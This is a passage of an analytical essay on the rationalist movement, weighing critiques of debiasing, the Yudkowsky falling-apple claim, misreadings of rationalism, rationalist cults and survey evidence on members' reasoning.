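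Rationalists could accept nearly all of this. Yudkowsky himself calculated how quickly the number of probabilities grows beyond what any brain can handle. The remaining dispute is over how often deliberate correction is worth the effort, and Goertzel offers no measurements.

Hanson argued, in a passage Econlib quotes, that some errors follow general trends while others are specific to one situation. If people can find a workable correction for a general trend, applying it will often take less effort than finding errors one at a time. The economist Arnold Kling replied that trial and error may take even less effort. He compared the search for truth to a parlour game in which other players call out "warmer" or "colder". Someone who makes many biased guesses in half an hour may end up closer than someone who makes a single unbiased one. Kling made an exception for confirmation bias, because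 a player who hears "colder" as "warmer" will never find the answer.

A reader pointed out the weakness in Kling's comparison. Players of the game find out when they have reached the target, but when people argue about why infant mortality is high in the United States, nobody tells them whether they are getting closer to the answer. Kling's exception, confirmation bias, is also a large one, because it is the bias that reviewers of debiasing courses found almost impossible to reduce.

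This objection changes the aim more than the others do, from removing errors to removing only those that do more harm than correcting them would. Hanson had allowed for it when he defined a bias as a "cheaply avoidable error". Someone who adopts the broader definition and tries to correct everything makes the mistake Goertzel warned about.

### Whether reasonable people can drift apart

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that two groups with the same information can become more and more certain of opposite views without being biased. He says people can reasonably drift apart, and can even predict that they will, when their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't clear how much it should change their beliefs.

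In one of his examples, a person looks for a few seconds at a string of letters with gaps and tries to complete it to make a word. This is possible if a coin landed heads and impossible if it landed tails. Finding a word proves that the coin landed heads, but finding none is harder to interpret, because there may be no word or the person may have missed it.

Suppose people find the word half the time when there is one. Someone who knows this should lower the probability of heads to one third after finding nothing. The average belief afterwards is then

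0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%,

as conservation of expected evidence requires. But suppose the person is unsure how good they are at such puzzles and lowers the probability only to 42%. The average becomes

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 42% = 56.5%,

so people who do this will tend to drift towards heads. If others get strings that make a word only when the coin lands tails, they will drift towards tails.

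Looking at the string still helps them, since it lowers their expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.17. Dorst proves that a series of such steps can make people's opinions predictably diverge even though each step improves a person's expected accuracy. He suggests that looking for flaws in an unwelcome study is the same kind of search. A reader who finds a flaw has good reason to dismiss the study, while a reader who finds none may suspect they missed one.

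One reply is that the ambiguity need not last. A person who did fifty of these puzzles and kept score would learn how often they miss a word, and could then move to 33% as the rule requires. This would lower their expected squared error slightly further, from about 0.172 to 0.167. Similarly, a reader who finds serious flaws in three out of five unwelcome studies should also place less trust in the welcome ones they didn't check. Failing to do so seems a real error, even if each step was sensible at the time.

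Dorst's argument is still a useful warning against inferring irrationality just because two sides have moved apart. Some cases of polarisation would no longer count as errors, but the aim would still be to remove errors. There may be less polarisation of this kind than he supposes, because Guess and Coppock found that people on both sides usually shift their views in the direction of the evidence they read.

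### The wrong list of errors

In *What are the optimal biases to overcome?* (August 2012), the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz accepted that people could become more rational but thought that rationalists were working on the wrong problems. He argued that Kahneman and Tversky chose the errors that were easiest to prove because they were trying to convince other academics that people are irrational. In his view, they spun a wheel before asking about African countries because no economist could claim that the answers were rational, not because such wheels do much damage in the world.

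Later researchers followed them, and rationalists followed the researchers, even taking questions for their rationality tests from the same experiments. But when Swartz asked himself why ordinary people don't get what they want, he concluded that their biggest problem was more often procrastination or fear, and rarely anchoring or framing.

Swartz's main example was Yudkowsky's own nonprofit, which had struggled for years until Luke Muehlhauser took over as executive director. Swartz reports that Yudkowsky readily agreed that Muehlhauser had done more than he had for the organisation's goals. Muehlhauser had bought a copy of *Nonprofits for Dummies* and followed its advice. He was no better than Yudkowsky at avoiding the standard biases, and often said that he was still learning techniques from him. Swartz therefore recommended working out what your goals really are, listing your biggest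 problems objectively, and reading the beginner's book before trying something new and risky.

The history is broadly right. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they studied errors mainly to learn how the mind works, much as other psychologists study visual illusions, so they had no reason to choose the most harmful errors. But one nonprofit is weak evidence about what holds people back in general, and a new director may succeed for many reasons.

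The two lists also overlap more than Swartz allowed. One of his readers noticed that his own series of essays taught people to resist confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error without naming them. Cognitive biases also make it hard to list one's biggest problems objectively. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, can seriously damage a small organisation with a deadline, though Swartz counted it among the lesser problems.

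Stanovich, a Meliorist by background, has a similar doubt about the usual list. He distinguishes three causes of error. Some people lack the mental capacity to override a quick answer, others have it but don't stop to think, and others never learned the statistics they need. But he attributes belief in conspiracy theories and astrology mostly to a fourth cause, harmful ideas picked up from others. He notes that Pinker concedes in his book that correcting the familiar biases will not cure these beliefs.

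Swartz's argument changes which errors to correct but keeps the same aim. He wanted people to achieve their goals, which is what Yudkowsky meant by instrumental rationality. CFAR's instructors came to a similar view, and exercises such as goal factoring are much closer to Swartz's advice than to the wheel experiment.

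## How the project is misread

Gigerenzer and Swartz knew roughly what rationalists were trying to do and thought they should do something else. Other critics object to views that few rationalists hold. They think rationalists prefer reasoning to observation, accept nothing but data, want to be rid of emotion, or believe they have already overcome bias and can rebuild human knowledge from scratch. The first two can hardly both be true, but all four have some basis in the movement's name or its members' writing.

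### Reasoning without observation

The word "rationalist" already had other meanings. In philosophy, rationalists such as Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz held that people have some knowledge that does not come from experience. For example, we seem to know through reason that one and one must make two everywhere and always, which nobody could observe. Watching people put apples together shows only that one and one have made two every time so far. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume thought that our knowledge of the world comes from experience. Since the seventeenth century, "rationalist" has also meant a person who rejects religious authority.

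Philosophical rationalists also studied the world by observation. Alexander notes at Slate Star Codex that Descartes cut open living dogs to feel how the heart beats. Leibniz worked on geology and medicine, founded scientific societies and called for an international database of research. Hume, an empiricist, accepted abstract reasoning about numbers. The two schools disagreed about where some knowledge comes from and how certain it can be, and an experimenter could belong to either.

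The atheist blogger Stephanie Zvan wrote in *Why I Am Not a Rationalist* (2014) that she was not a rationalist because she was an empiricist. She saw no value in "logical" arguments that start from intuition and common sense instead of data, and argued that even well-regulated thinking gives bad results when its inputs are bad. She did not reject logic, and had led workshops on how to evaluate scientific results. But she objected that rationalists treat clear thinking as the main route to right answers, when people have mostly learned about the world by building on each other's research. In her experience, rationalists "think but they don't study", and theorise about society from what they remember of introductory courses.

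In his reply, *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, Alexander accused her of confusing two kinds of rationalism and misunderstanding both. He compared her to someone who reads that the politician Ron Paul is a libertarian and assumes he believes in free will, because philosophers use the word that way. As evidence he cited Yudkowsky's *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006), a short text in the style of a sermon, which Alexander calls the movement's founding document. Its sixth virtue is empiricism and its eleventh is scholarship. Yudkowsky tells readers that they can't map a city from a bedroom with their eyes shut, and have to walk through the streets and draw what they see. Alexander also mentioned Gwern, who took many drugs and supplements and analysed their effects on his sleep, mood and test scores. Alexander granted that something was wrong with this, but denied that the problem was a lack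 of empiricism.

He is clearly right about that, although Zvan had noticed that the modern movement talks more about collecting evidence than the philosophers did. He is less convincing about study, for which he cites a survey in which 20% of rationalists over 35 had a PhD. But Zvan was complaining about people who theorise outside the subjects they know, and a doctorate in physics doesn't stop anyone from doing that.

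They also had a real disagreement. Zvan put data above reasoning. She thought conclusions are only as good as the information behind them, so people should give opinions on fewer subjects and listen to experts. Alexander answered that life consists of "limited, confusing, contradictory, and maliciously doctored facts", which somebody has to judge. He argued that a stubborn creationist would accept evolution if she could watch three billion years of it from a time machine, while a more reasonable person needs only a couple of good textbooks, and Darwin worked it out without them. Access to data doesn't explain why some people need so much more evidence than others. Somebody also has to think of the explanation. However many crystallographers took X-ray pictures of DNA, one of them still had to suggest that it might be a helix.

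Zvan's advice works well where experts mostly agree. It helps less in cases like Bem's ninety experiments on precognition, where the published data strongly supported a conclusion that most scientists rightly doubted. Alexander conceded that she was partly right to call rationality an individual endeavour. He compared it to martial arts, which people learn from others but have to perform alone.

He also wrote that the two rationalisms share only a name, which slightly exaggerates the difference. A learner needs some assumptions before it can learn anything from data, so modern rationalists agree with Descartes that observation alone is not enough. But they treat a prior as a starting guess that they revise with evidence, whereas Descartes was looking for certainty.

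The name misleads even sympathetic readers. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recalls in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that he was "intensely confused" when he first heard of rationalists, because he had studied the early modern ones at college. He decided that today's rationalists are almost the opposite, because they are empiricists.

### What a clever mind could learn from an apple

Alexander ended his reply to Zvan by writing that a superintelligence "can take a grain of sand and envision the entire universe". The armchair thinkers she had in mind could have written the same thing. Yudkowsky had made a similar claim at length in *That Alien Message* (2008), which is partly a short story.

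In the story, the average person on Earth has an IQ of 140, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. People notice stars brightening or dimming, one every second. Over a month and a half, the changes spell out a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, scientists settle on two theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a kind of computer program. To test a theory, they show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the grid, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later, a second grid arrives that fits the first theory and none of the leading versions of the second. A third grid forces a major change to the physics they had worked out for the five-dimensional space.

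Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Everyone in the story relies on observation, and the scientists keep correcting their ideas as new data arrive. Yudkowsky also explicitly says there is a limit to what anyone can infer. One more bit of data (a single yes or no) cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and data unrelated to a question provide no information about it. But a reader who remembers only the apple could easily conclude that rationalists think a clever enough mind hardly needs to observe anything.

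A computational physicist who blogs as titotal attacked the claim about the apple in 2023. Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them dropping side by side without approaching each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. (titotal's own figure for the movement is more than ten times too small, which only makes the effect look harder to see than it is.)

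The webcam would show that things accelerate downwards, but many theories predict that. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's theory, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lay just out of view. General relativity is even harder to reach, because physicists needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to distinguish it from Newton's theory. titotal also admitted to tricking readers with the pictures of an apple and some grass at the top of the article, which were computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

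Defenders of the claim point out that the equations of general relativity would fit in under a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, while one image can contain millions of bits. titotal replies that the amount of data matters less than what it is about, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on would record a lot of data that reveals almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every theory that a computer could run and gives the simpler ones more weight, roughly halving the prior for each extra bit a theory takes to write down. Suppose general relativity takes 100 bits more than "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate". Its prior odds against the simpler rule are then 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 to 10³⁰. Both theories predict the same three frames of the falling apple, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds don't change. General relativity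 would be on the superintelligence's list, as Yudkowsky said, but so would an enormous number of wrong theories of the same length, and the frames would give no reason to pick it out. titotal read Yudkowsky as saying that general relativity would become fairly probable, and that stronger claim is wrong.

In the more modest summary in LessWrong's rerun of the essay, the frames would reveal only something like Galileo's rule that falling objects accelerate steadily. titotal accepts that a superintelligence could soon find this rule likely. But the summary's "one or two frames" are too few, because two frames show movement, a third gives a rate of acceleration, and a fourth is needed to test whether that rate is constant.

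### Nothing but data

People sometimes imagine that a rational person accepts only established facts and waits to decide until all of them are known. Clear examples of this misreading aimed at the rationalist movement seem to be few. One is in an interview with Galef in Gizmodo's *Why you're probably not as rational as you think you are*. The interviewer asked how anyone could meaningfully talk about being rational when people always decide with insufficient information, and suggested that they may be no more or less rational than someone who knows different things.

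Galef answered that rationality depends on the information a person has. Two people with different information can both reason well and disagree, but there are still better and worse ways to use what they know. A randomised experiment with 100,000 people is incomplete evidence, but it is less incomplete than a few anecdotes.

She had already traced the idea to fiction in a 2011 talk called *The Straw Vulcan*, which *Communicating rationality to the public* reproduces in full. A Straw Vulcan is a character who is supposed to be logical but follows a caricature of logic, so that more emotional characters can save the day. The name comes from the website TV Tropes and refers to Spock, the half-Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*. In one episode, an unknown black shape threatens the ship. Captain Kirk asks Spock for advice, and Spock says he has no analysis "due to insufficient information".

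Galef objects that getting information takes money or time, or carries risk. Suppose someone is 70% sure which of two repairs will fix a machine, and choosing correctly is worth $100 more than choosing wrongly. Perfect information would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 100%, so it is worth at most $30. If getting it would cost $40 in fees and delay, it is rational to go ahead now with the repair that is more likely to work.

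Galef found the same caricature in Gigerenzer, who described how a rational man would choose a wife. He would work out the probability and value of every consequence of marrying each candidate, and after years of research he would find that the woman he chose had already married someone else. Gigerenzer meant this as an argument against calculation. Galef replied that anyone who wanted the best outcome would have included the time lost to research in the calculation.

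A related misreading is that rational people value only what they can measure. Galef quotes a message board where someone imagined a rational driver refusing a beautiful road because another was 0.2 miles shorter and would save 0.015 litres of petrol. One of Galef's friends said she was trying to be less rational, by which she meant that she wanted to relax and enjoy sunsets. Galef suspects that the misreading comes partly from economists, who often use money as a stand-in for happiness because it is easy to count. But money and productivity are useful only for getting other things, so it makes no sense to value them and nothing else.

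Critics have published the complaint about numbers, but usually about people other than rationalists. Prospect's *Steven Pinker and the limits of reason* says Pinker's book describes a "world of calculation and quantified chances" with no room for conscience or empathy. Yglesias quotes an *Atlantic* article by Annie Lowrey that mocks "Facts Man", who keeps raising scientific facts at other people's expense, but the quoted passage doesn't mention rationalists. Yglesias himself says rationalists advise people to be more bloodless and to gather all available facts, which is a fair description of their manners. He also says they want to make good predictions from imperfect information.

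One line in the *Twelve Virtues* does suggest that facts alone should determine what people believe. Yudkowsky tells readers to let the winds of evidence blow them about like a leaf, "with no direction of your own". Someone who did only this would believe the last speaker without weighing the evidence, even if that speaker was the advocate who reports only the heads. But a paragraph later, Yudkowsky warns that people who pick and choose from their evidence know less the more of it they gather. Under another virtue, he adds that each piece of evidence should move a belief by exactly the right amount, which takes probability theory to work out. Critics like to quote the line about the leaf, and someone who sees only that line will get the wrong idea.

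Some outsiders describe the position accurately. Rothman (2021), in *The New Yorker*, writes that rationalists take in new information like everyone else, but self-consciously, because new facts don't all matter equally.

### Logic without feeling

Critics also usually invoke Spock when they accuse rationalists of wanting to suppress emotion. Matthew Sweet makes this charge most clearly in Ribbonfarm's *Zorba, Spock, or Voldemort?* (2017). He says that rationalists try to flatten the highs and lows of experience because they think this will help them see reality more accurately. He contrasts Zorba, from the novel *Zorba the Greek*, who sings, weeps and dances, with the book's English narrator, who examines every feeling before he lets it in and so misses both grief and joy. Sweet fears that people who try to become Spock may end up like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, who cannot love.

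Sweet doesn't quote any rationalists, including Yudkowsky, who tells readers in the *Twelve Virtues* to give up an emotion that rests on a mistaken belief and "feel fully that emotion which fits the facts". Yudkowsky's example is a piece of iron coming towards your face. Fear is a mistake if you believe the iron is hot and it is cool, and calm is a mistake if you believe it is cool and it is hot. A person who stops denying a painful fact may therefore feel more than before. Yudkowsky develops the idea in *Feeling Rational*, which LessWrong's rerun summarizes as saying that a rational belief in good news leads to rational happiness. However, emotions should not change beliefs about events that don't depend on them. For example, being angry about a theft is not evidence about who did it.

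Galef's talk goes further into how emotion and reasoning work together. Emotion gives people the goals they use reason to pursue. Someone who didn't care about any outcome more than another would have no reason to do anything, including finding out the truth. Spock overlooks this and sees emotion only as an obstacle to reaching a goal. Galef agrees that it often is one. Anxious people overestimate risks, and people who dislike hippies find it hard to judge an argument that sounds like something a hippie would say.

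Emotions may also help people choose. Galef describes patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio with damage to a part of the brain that produces emotional reactions to one's own thoughts. They could still reason about probabilities, but their jobs and relationships fell apart. Damasio offered one of them a pen or a cheap wallet. The man took about twenty minutes to pick the wallet, then left a message asking whether he could come back the next day and swap it for the pen. Such cases are evidence against the idea that Spock would be good at decisions, though they don't prove that the missing feelings caused the indecision, because brain injuries can do several kinds of damage at once.

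Reasoning can change feelings. A woman might be angry that her husband didn't ask about an important presentation, then realise that she never told him it was important. Galef calls the anger irrational because it depends on a false belief. Therapists use the same approach in cognitive behavioural therapy when they ask patients to write down the thought behind a painful emotion and list the evidence for that thought.

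Galef's talk treats intuition similarly. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Intuition fails here, but a chess master can glance at a board while walking past and see that white will win in three moves. Galef recommends relying on intuition when a person has a lot of relevant experience, or when important factors are hard to put into numbers, such as how much one likes a car. She recommends slower reasoning for unprecedented problems. When Kirk beats Spock at chess, Spock calls his approach illogical even though it worked.

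Sweet's view is closer to Galef's than it looks, since Sweet ends by recommending a mixture of Zorba and the Englishman, but they disagree about how far to trust the gut. Sweet thinks the gut is much harder to fool than reason. The Linda experiments suggest otherwise, because the description of Linda misled people's intuition and an explicit rule could correct it.

In a long comment, Venkatesh Rao, who runs Ribbonfarm and knows many leading rationalists, defended the suspicion behind Sweet's essay. He thinks outsiders shouldn't take rationalists' statements about emotion at face value. He believes rationalists are sincere, but that many of them try to flatten their emotional lives or end up doing so. Even when they study emotion carefully, he thinks, they study it as rationalists, which he considers one of the least interesting ways to look at it. Rao's only evidence is his acquaintance with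 these people, but his claim is about how they live, so quotations from Yudkowsky can't refute it. The *Twelve Virtues* gives his view some support, because in it Yudkowsky tells readers to evaluate their beliefs first and arrive at their emotions afterwards.

Galef closes her defence by saying that people who think they are acting rationally but keep getting bad results should conclude that they are "doing it wrong". If "rational" means whatever works best, this is true by definition, and no bad result could count against it. She admits that part of her disagreement with people who warn against being "too rational" is about words. Pinker argued similarly in reply to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who had written that relationships matter as well as rationality. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that this reply felt like cheating, because Gardner can't have meant that rationality is never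 any use. Even if rationality is defined as whatever works best, a workshop or blog that claims to make people more rational can still be criticised.

### Bias already overcome

Sam Kriss's *Child's Play*, a report in the March 2026 issue of *Harper's*, profiles young technology founders in San Francisco and describes the rationalists. He writes that rationalists believe most people's understanding of the world is hopelessly muddled, and that to reach the truth you must "abandon all existing modes of knowledge acquisition and start again from scratch". He says they chose Bayes' theorem as the method for rebuilding all human knowledge, and used it to discover the danger of a rogue superintelligent AI. Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026) reproduces the passage. The article is mocking, as Slashdot notes, so Kriss may have been exaggerating.

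Rationalists do think people's beliefs are muddled, their own included. The rest of the description fits Descartes better, since he proposed to set aside everything he could doubt and rebuild knowledge on what was left. Yudkowsky lists scholarship as a virtue and tells readers to "study many sciences and absorb their power as your own", and the movement took most of its ideas from existing work in psychology and statistics. Bayes' theorem also couldn't rebuild knowledge from nothing, because anyone who uses it must supply a prior and the likelihoods. Kriss also reverses the order of events, since Yudkowsky's work on AI came before the blogs.

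Kriss's reading is partly excusable. In *Why (Scott Alexander's) Bayesian Rationality Fails*, Briggs recalls that Alexander's old blog had Bayes' theorem as its slogan, followed by "all the rest is commentary". The line alludes to a story in which the rabbi Hillel sums up all of Jewish law in one sentence for an impatient visitor, says the rest is commentary, and tells him to go and study it. A reader who misses the joke could well think that rationalists expect one formula to do everything. Yudkowsky warns against that view in the *Twelve Virtues*, where he leaves the last virtue nameless and says that people who call the highest principle "Bayesian decision theory" may be describing it wrongly.

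A milder version of the charge is that rationalists think they have escaped bias. Zvan wrote that learning about biases ought to make people humble but often makes them arrogant, as if avoiding certain errors made their conclusions correct. Alexander left most of that passage out of his reply, but he answered her remark that she had yet to see any emphasis on humility. He quoted Yudkowsky's eighth virtue, humility, which means taking specific precautions against one's own errors. Yudkowsky writes that confessing you are fallible and then doing nothing about it is "boasting of your modesty".

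In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), Alexander invents a critic who has read nothing about rationality. The critic says that rationalists don't realise nobody is perfectly rational, think they can work everything out without expert knowledge, reject universities and imitate Spock. Alexander answers that rationalists keep trying to get people to call them "aspiring rationalists", but the phrase is too long to catch on. He adds that many keep public lists of their mistakes, and that they have a standard objection, "Chesterton's fence", to abolishing an institution without knowing why it exists. The skulls in his title stand for earlier movements that tried to remake society by reason and did great harm. He expects rationalists to make terrible mistakes too, but hopes they will be new ones.

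He also concedes that there was "a lot of this" in the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Some critics may have formed an opinion of the movement then that was accurate but is now out of date.

The first reader to comment objected that Alexander had invented a weak critic to refute. The reader said the writer Will Wilkinson had made a stronger criticism, that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson elsewhere, and that people do make the weak criticisms. One of them had posted a picture of Spock in the same discussion. Both points seem fair. Correcting common misunderstandings is worthwhile, but it doesn't answer Wilkinson, and an essay that deals only with the weakest critics can leave readers thinking there are no better ones.

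The tone of rationalist writing, as much as its content, suggests that rationalists think they have already overcome their biases. A reader of Alexander's reply to Zvan liked the movement's principles but was put off by its name, which sounded to her like a claim to be rational already. She also found the writing very confident, with few hedges. In the *Twelve Virtues*, Yudkowsky writes about humility in the voice of a sage, and three virtues later he promises that people who learn enough sciences will become "vaster than mountains". A critic in The New Atlantis goes further, saying that rationalists are alert to rationalization in the ideas other people have inherited but hardly worry about it in their own. That is unfair to the *Twelve Virtues*, where Yudkowsky warns that every flaw people learn to detect makes them stupider if they look for flaws selectively.

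Quotations like these show what rationalists profess. One commenter on the skulls essay distinguished what rationalists do from what they have discussed and are aware of, and most of Alexander's evidence concerns their awareness. For example, he mentions that a member had the *Twelve Virtues* hanging on the wall of his group house, but a person can do that and still be overconfident.

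## Whether rationalists practise what they describe

The economist Tyler Cowen, who reads and enjoys LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, told the journalist Ezra Klein on a podcast that he would approve of rationalists much more if they called themselves the irrationality community. In the exchange, which he posted as *Excerpt from my chat with Ezra* (2017), he called the movement "just another kind of religion" and an "extremely culturally specific way of viewing the world". He saw nothing wrong with that in itself, but he objected to the notion that rationalists have found the true, objective vantage point, and thought that travel would cure people of it.

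### A culture or a neutral standard

Galef answered in *Contra Tyler, on "Is rationality a religion?"* that nearly everyone is overconfident, including rationalists. But she sees rationalists try to compensate at least sometimes, which she almost never sees other people do. Rationalists ask for criticism of their own ideas, admit uncertainty, and say which premises their moral views depend on.

She compares rationalists with people in general, which is a low standard for such an educated group. Scholars also ask for criticism before they publish. People who try to compensate for their biases may still fail, since the students without a bias blind spot made just as many errors as the rest.

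The economist Bryan Caplan, an admirer of the movement, made the claim that Cowen disliked when he wrote in Bet On It's *What's Wrong With the Rationality Community* that applied Bayesianism and an acute awareness of bias "provide the one true, objective vantage point". Bayes' theorem may well be the same for everyone, but it doesn't supply a prior. People who read the same blogs and go to the same parties tend to share priors, and a conclusion that rests on a shared prior can look to them like plain reasoning.

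Caplan thought this had happened twice. He accused rationalists of dogmatically dismissing strong counterexamples to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He also thought they took "sci-fi" scenarios, such as hostile AI, far too seriously. He attributed both errors to taste, because one-sentence theories and carefully built scenarios appeal to logical minds. Alexander replied in a comment at Econlib (2017), citing a survey in which many academic philosophers also judged acts by their consequences. Hanson replied on Twitter that calling a scenario weird only restates the claim that it is unlikely. Hanson seems right about that. Disliking science fiction is also a matter of taste, and educated people once dismissed reports of meteorites in a similar way.

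A reader of Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay about skulls made Cowen's point easier to assess by arguing that when a close-knit subculture makes odd claims, outsiders may reasonably guess that the claims come from its customs and not from universal reason. This is a sensible prior for someone who hasn't looked at the arguments, but it doesn't show whether a particular argument is sound. One rationalist who answered Cowen at length accepted part of the criticism, and complained that so many members had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they all absorb the same ideas.

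### The same few writers

The writer Sheon Han followed rationalist blogs from 2015 until they became tedious. In *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Han praises much about rationalists, including their book reviews and their early grasp of how serious COVID-19 would be. But Han thinks that Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning from first principles often leads him to work out what others already have. In a post on whether a universal basic income would end poverty, for example, Yudkowsky argues from an imaginary country called Anoxistan and hardly engages with the research on basic income. Ten years earlier, Zvan had similarly complained that rationalists think but don't study.

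Han also finds rationalists' reading narrow. They draw on a small set of favourite books, such as *Seeing Like a State* and *The Power Broker*, and otherwise cite one another, the Sequences and Alexander, whom Han calls "a father figure whose approval everyone craves". Han calls the result a fandom, which is less sinister than a cult.

The economist Glen Weyl reached a similar view, though he began as more of a critic. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) withdrew months of attacks on the movement, admitting that he had singled it out unfairly and confused it with Silicon Valley as a whole. After reading a few dozen of its most cited posts, he still thought its influences were less diverse than the required courses at a university like Stanford. He found rationalists open to many ideas, but only when expressed in the community's own terms. These are impressions, though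 anyone could test them by counting the sources that rationalist posts cite.

Shared reading matters because it makes agreement less informative. Suppose ten bloggers estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten has a variance of 0.1. But if any two bloggers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, because they rely on the same sources, the variance of the average is

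0.6 + 0.4 / 10 = 0.64.

The ten estimates then give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A reader who treats ten agreeing blogs as ten independent judgements will be badly overconfident, even if every blogger was careful.

### Long arguments and unofficial authorities

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), also in *Asterisk*, the rationalist Ozy Brennan examines what happens when members of the movement act on unusual conclusions. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups on its edge, and counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Another group, Leverage Research, set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its researchers came to believe in demons, and its factions ended up fighting each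 other through occult rituals.

Most of Brennan's interviewees said the groups' beliefs themselves were the main cause, though academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse for a leader's control. The Zizians, for instance, had argued for years for a version of decision theory under which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

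Brennan traces part of the danger to two traits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", the willingness to pursue a goal in unusual ways or by breaking rules. Most people are protected from the bad arguments they accept because they don't act on them, but a person with both traits loses that protection.

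Distrust of experts can also lead to more deference. Someone who decides that mainstream opinion is wrong, but can't do better alone, may look for a person who seems to have thought about it more. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities". Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have sought this role. According to Brennan, he shows little interest in running a cult and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But the Sequences suggest that an art of thinking could solve readers' problems and put them among the few who shape the future, and Brennan says bluntly that this is not true.

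Brennan advises readers to believe a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable. A long argument, like a project in which every step must succeed, fails if any step fails, and slight overconfidence about each step compounds. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 35% chance. If the chance for each step is really 80%, the total drops to 11%, so overestimating each step by ten percentage points makes the conclusion look more than three times as probable as it is.

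Ten interviews, some with Brennan's own friends and former partners, can suggest how groups go wrong but not how often. One interviewee thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Testing that would require comparing the movement with other networks of young people who live and work together. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional", and noticed that groups did better when they had an outside goal, such as learning to program, than when they spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology. Programmers can see when their code doesn't run, but people can rarely test a theory about a housemate's hidden motives so clearly. Steadier people may also be more likely to choose practical projects.

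### Doubts about the benefits

Will Wilkinson, whose criticism Alexander set aside in his skulls essay, asked on Twitter in 2017 why anyone should bother to avoid the most common errors. He wrote that doing so brings surprisingly few personal benefits, and that being right may not be so great if people's mistakes hold their friendships and identities together. He also saw little interest among rationalists in cultivating the motives that make a person care about the truth. That complaint is unfair to CFAR, whose workshops spent a lot of time on emotions, but his doubt about the personal benefits is harder to answer.

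Alexander had made the first complaint himself eight years earlier. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), he asked what people gain from formally studying the techniques on LessWrong, beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He counted only practical benefits, such as money, status and scientific discovery, and excluded philosophical insight and the pleasure of understanding things. When a LessWrong member invited others to list such practical benefits, only a handful replied, and most of their answers weren't very practical. Alexander expected even those answers to overstate the benefits, since people who have spent months learning something want to believe it helped. He could think of almost no practical benefits in his own life.

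He guessed that the correlation between this kind of rationality and success was about 0.1. If so, someone one standard deviation above average in rationality should expect to be a tenth of a standard deviation above average in success. That would put them ahead of about 54% of people.

Alexander gave several reasons why the effect might be so small. Good decisions are useless to people who lack the willpower to carry them out. Most people already think fairly clearly about their own business, even if their political views are wild. And many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning. Calculus describes how pool balls move, but studying it won't make anyone good at pool. He proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or so and note how often a rationalist technique had a serious chance of changing the result. When he tried this for a few days, he found that he almost never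 used one.

Salamon replied in the comments with a list of common mistakes that better reasoning should prevent. For example, some people train for years for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. These are serious mistakes, but common sense would prevent most of them, and Alexander was asking what the special techniques add to it.

Years later, when he reviewed Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* at Astral Codex Ten, he had not changed his mind much. He recalled that many early members moved on to other things partly because learning that biases existed "didn't really seem to help much". CFAR's founders were the ones who stayed to look for something that would help.

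### Five questions for LessWrong readers

CFAR added five questions about common reasoning errors to LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers, and 1,101 people answered at least one. The analysis combined five measures of involvement, such as how much of the Sequences a person had read and whether they went to meetups. It then compared the most involved third of respondents with the least involved third.

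In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at the unmarried George, and if she isn't, the married Jack is looking at her. Another question was Tversky and Kahneman's problem about the two hospitals. In a third, respondents chose between three migraine drugs, one of which was plainly worse than another and so might make that other drug look better than it was.

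| Answer that suggests less bias | Earlier published study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, a married person is looking at an unmarried one | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| The smaller hospital has more unusual days | 22% | 75% | 93% |
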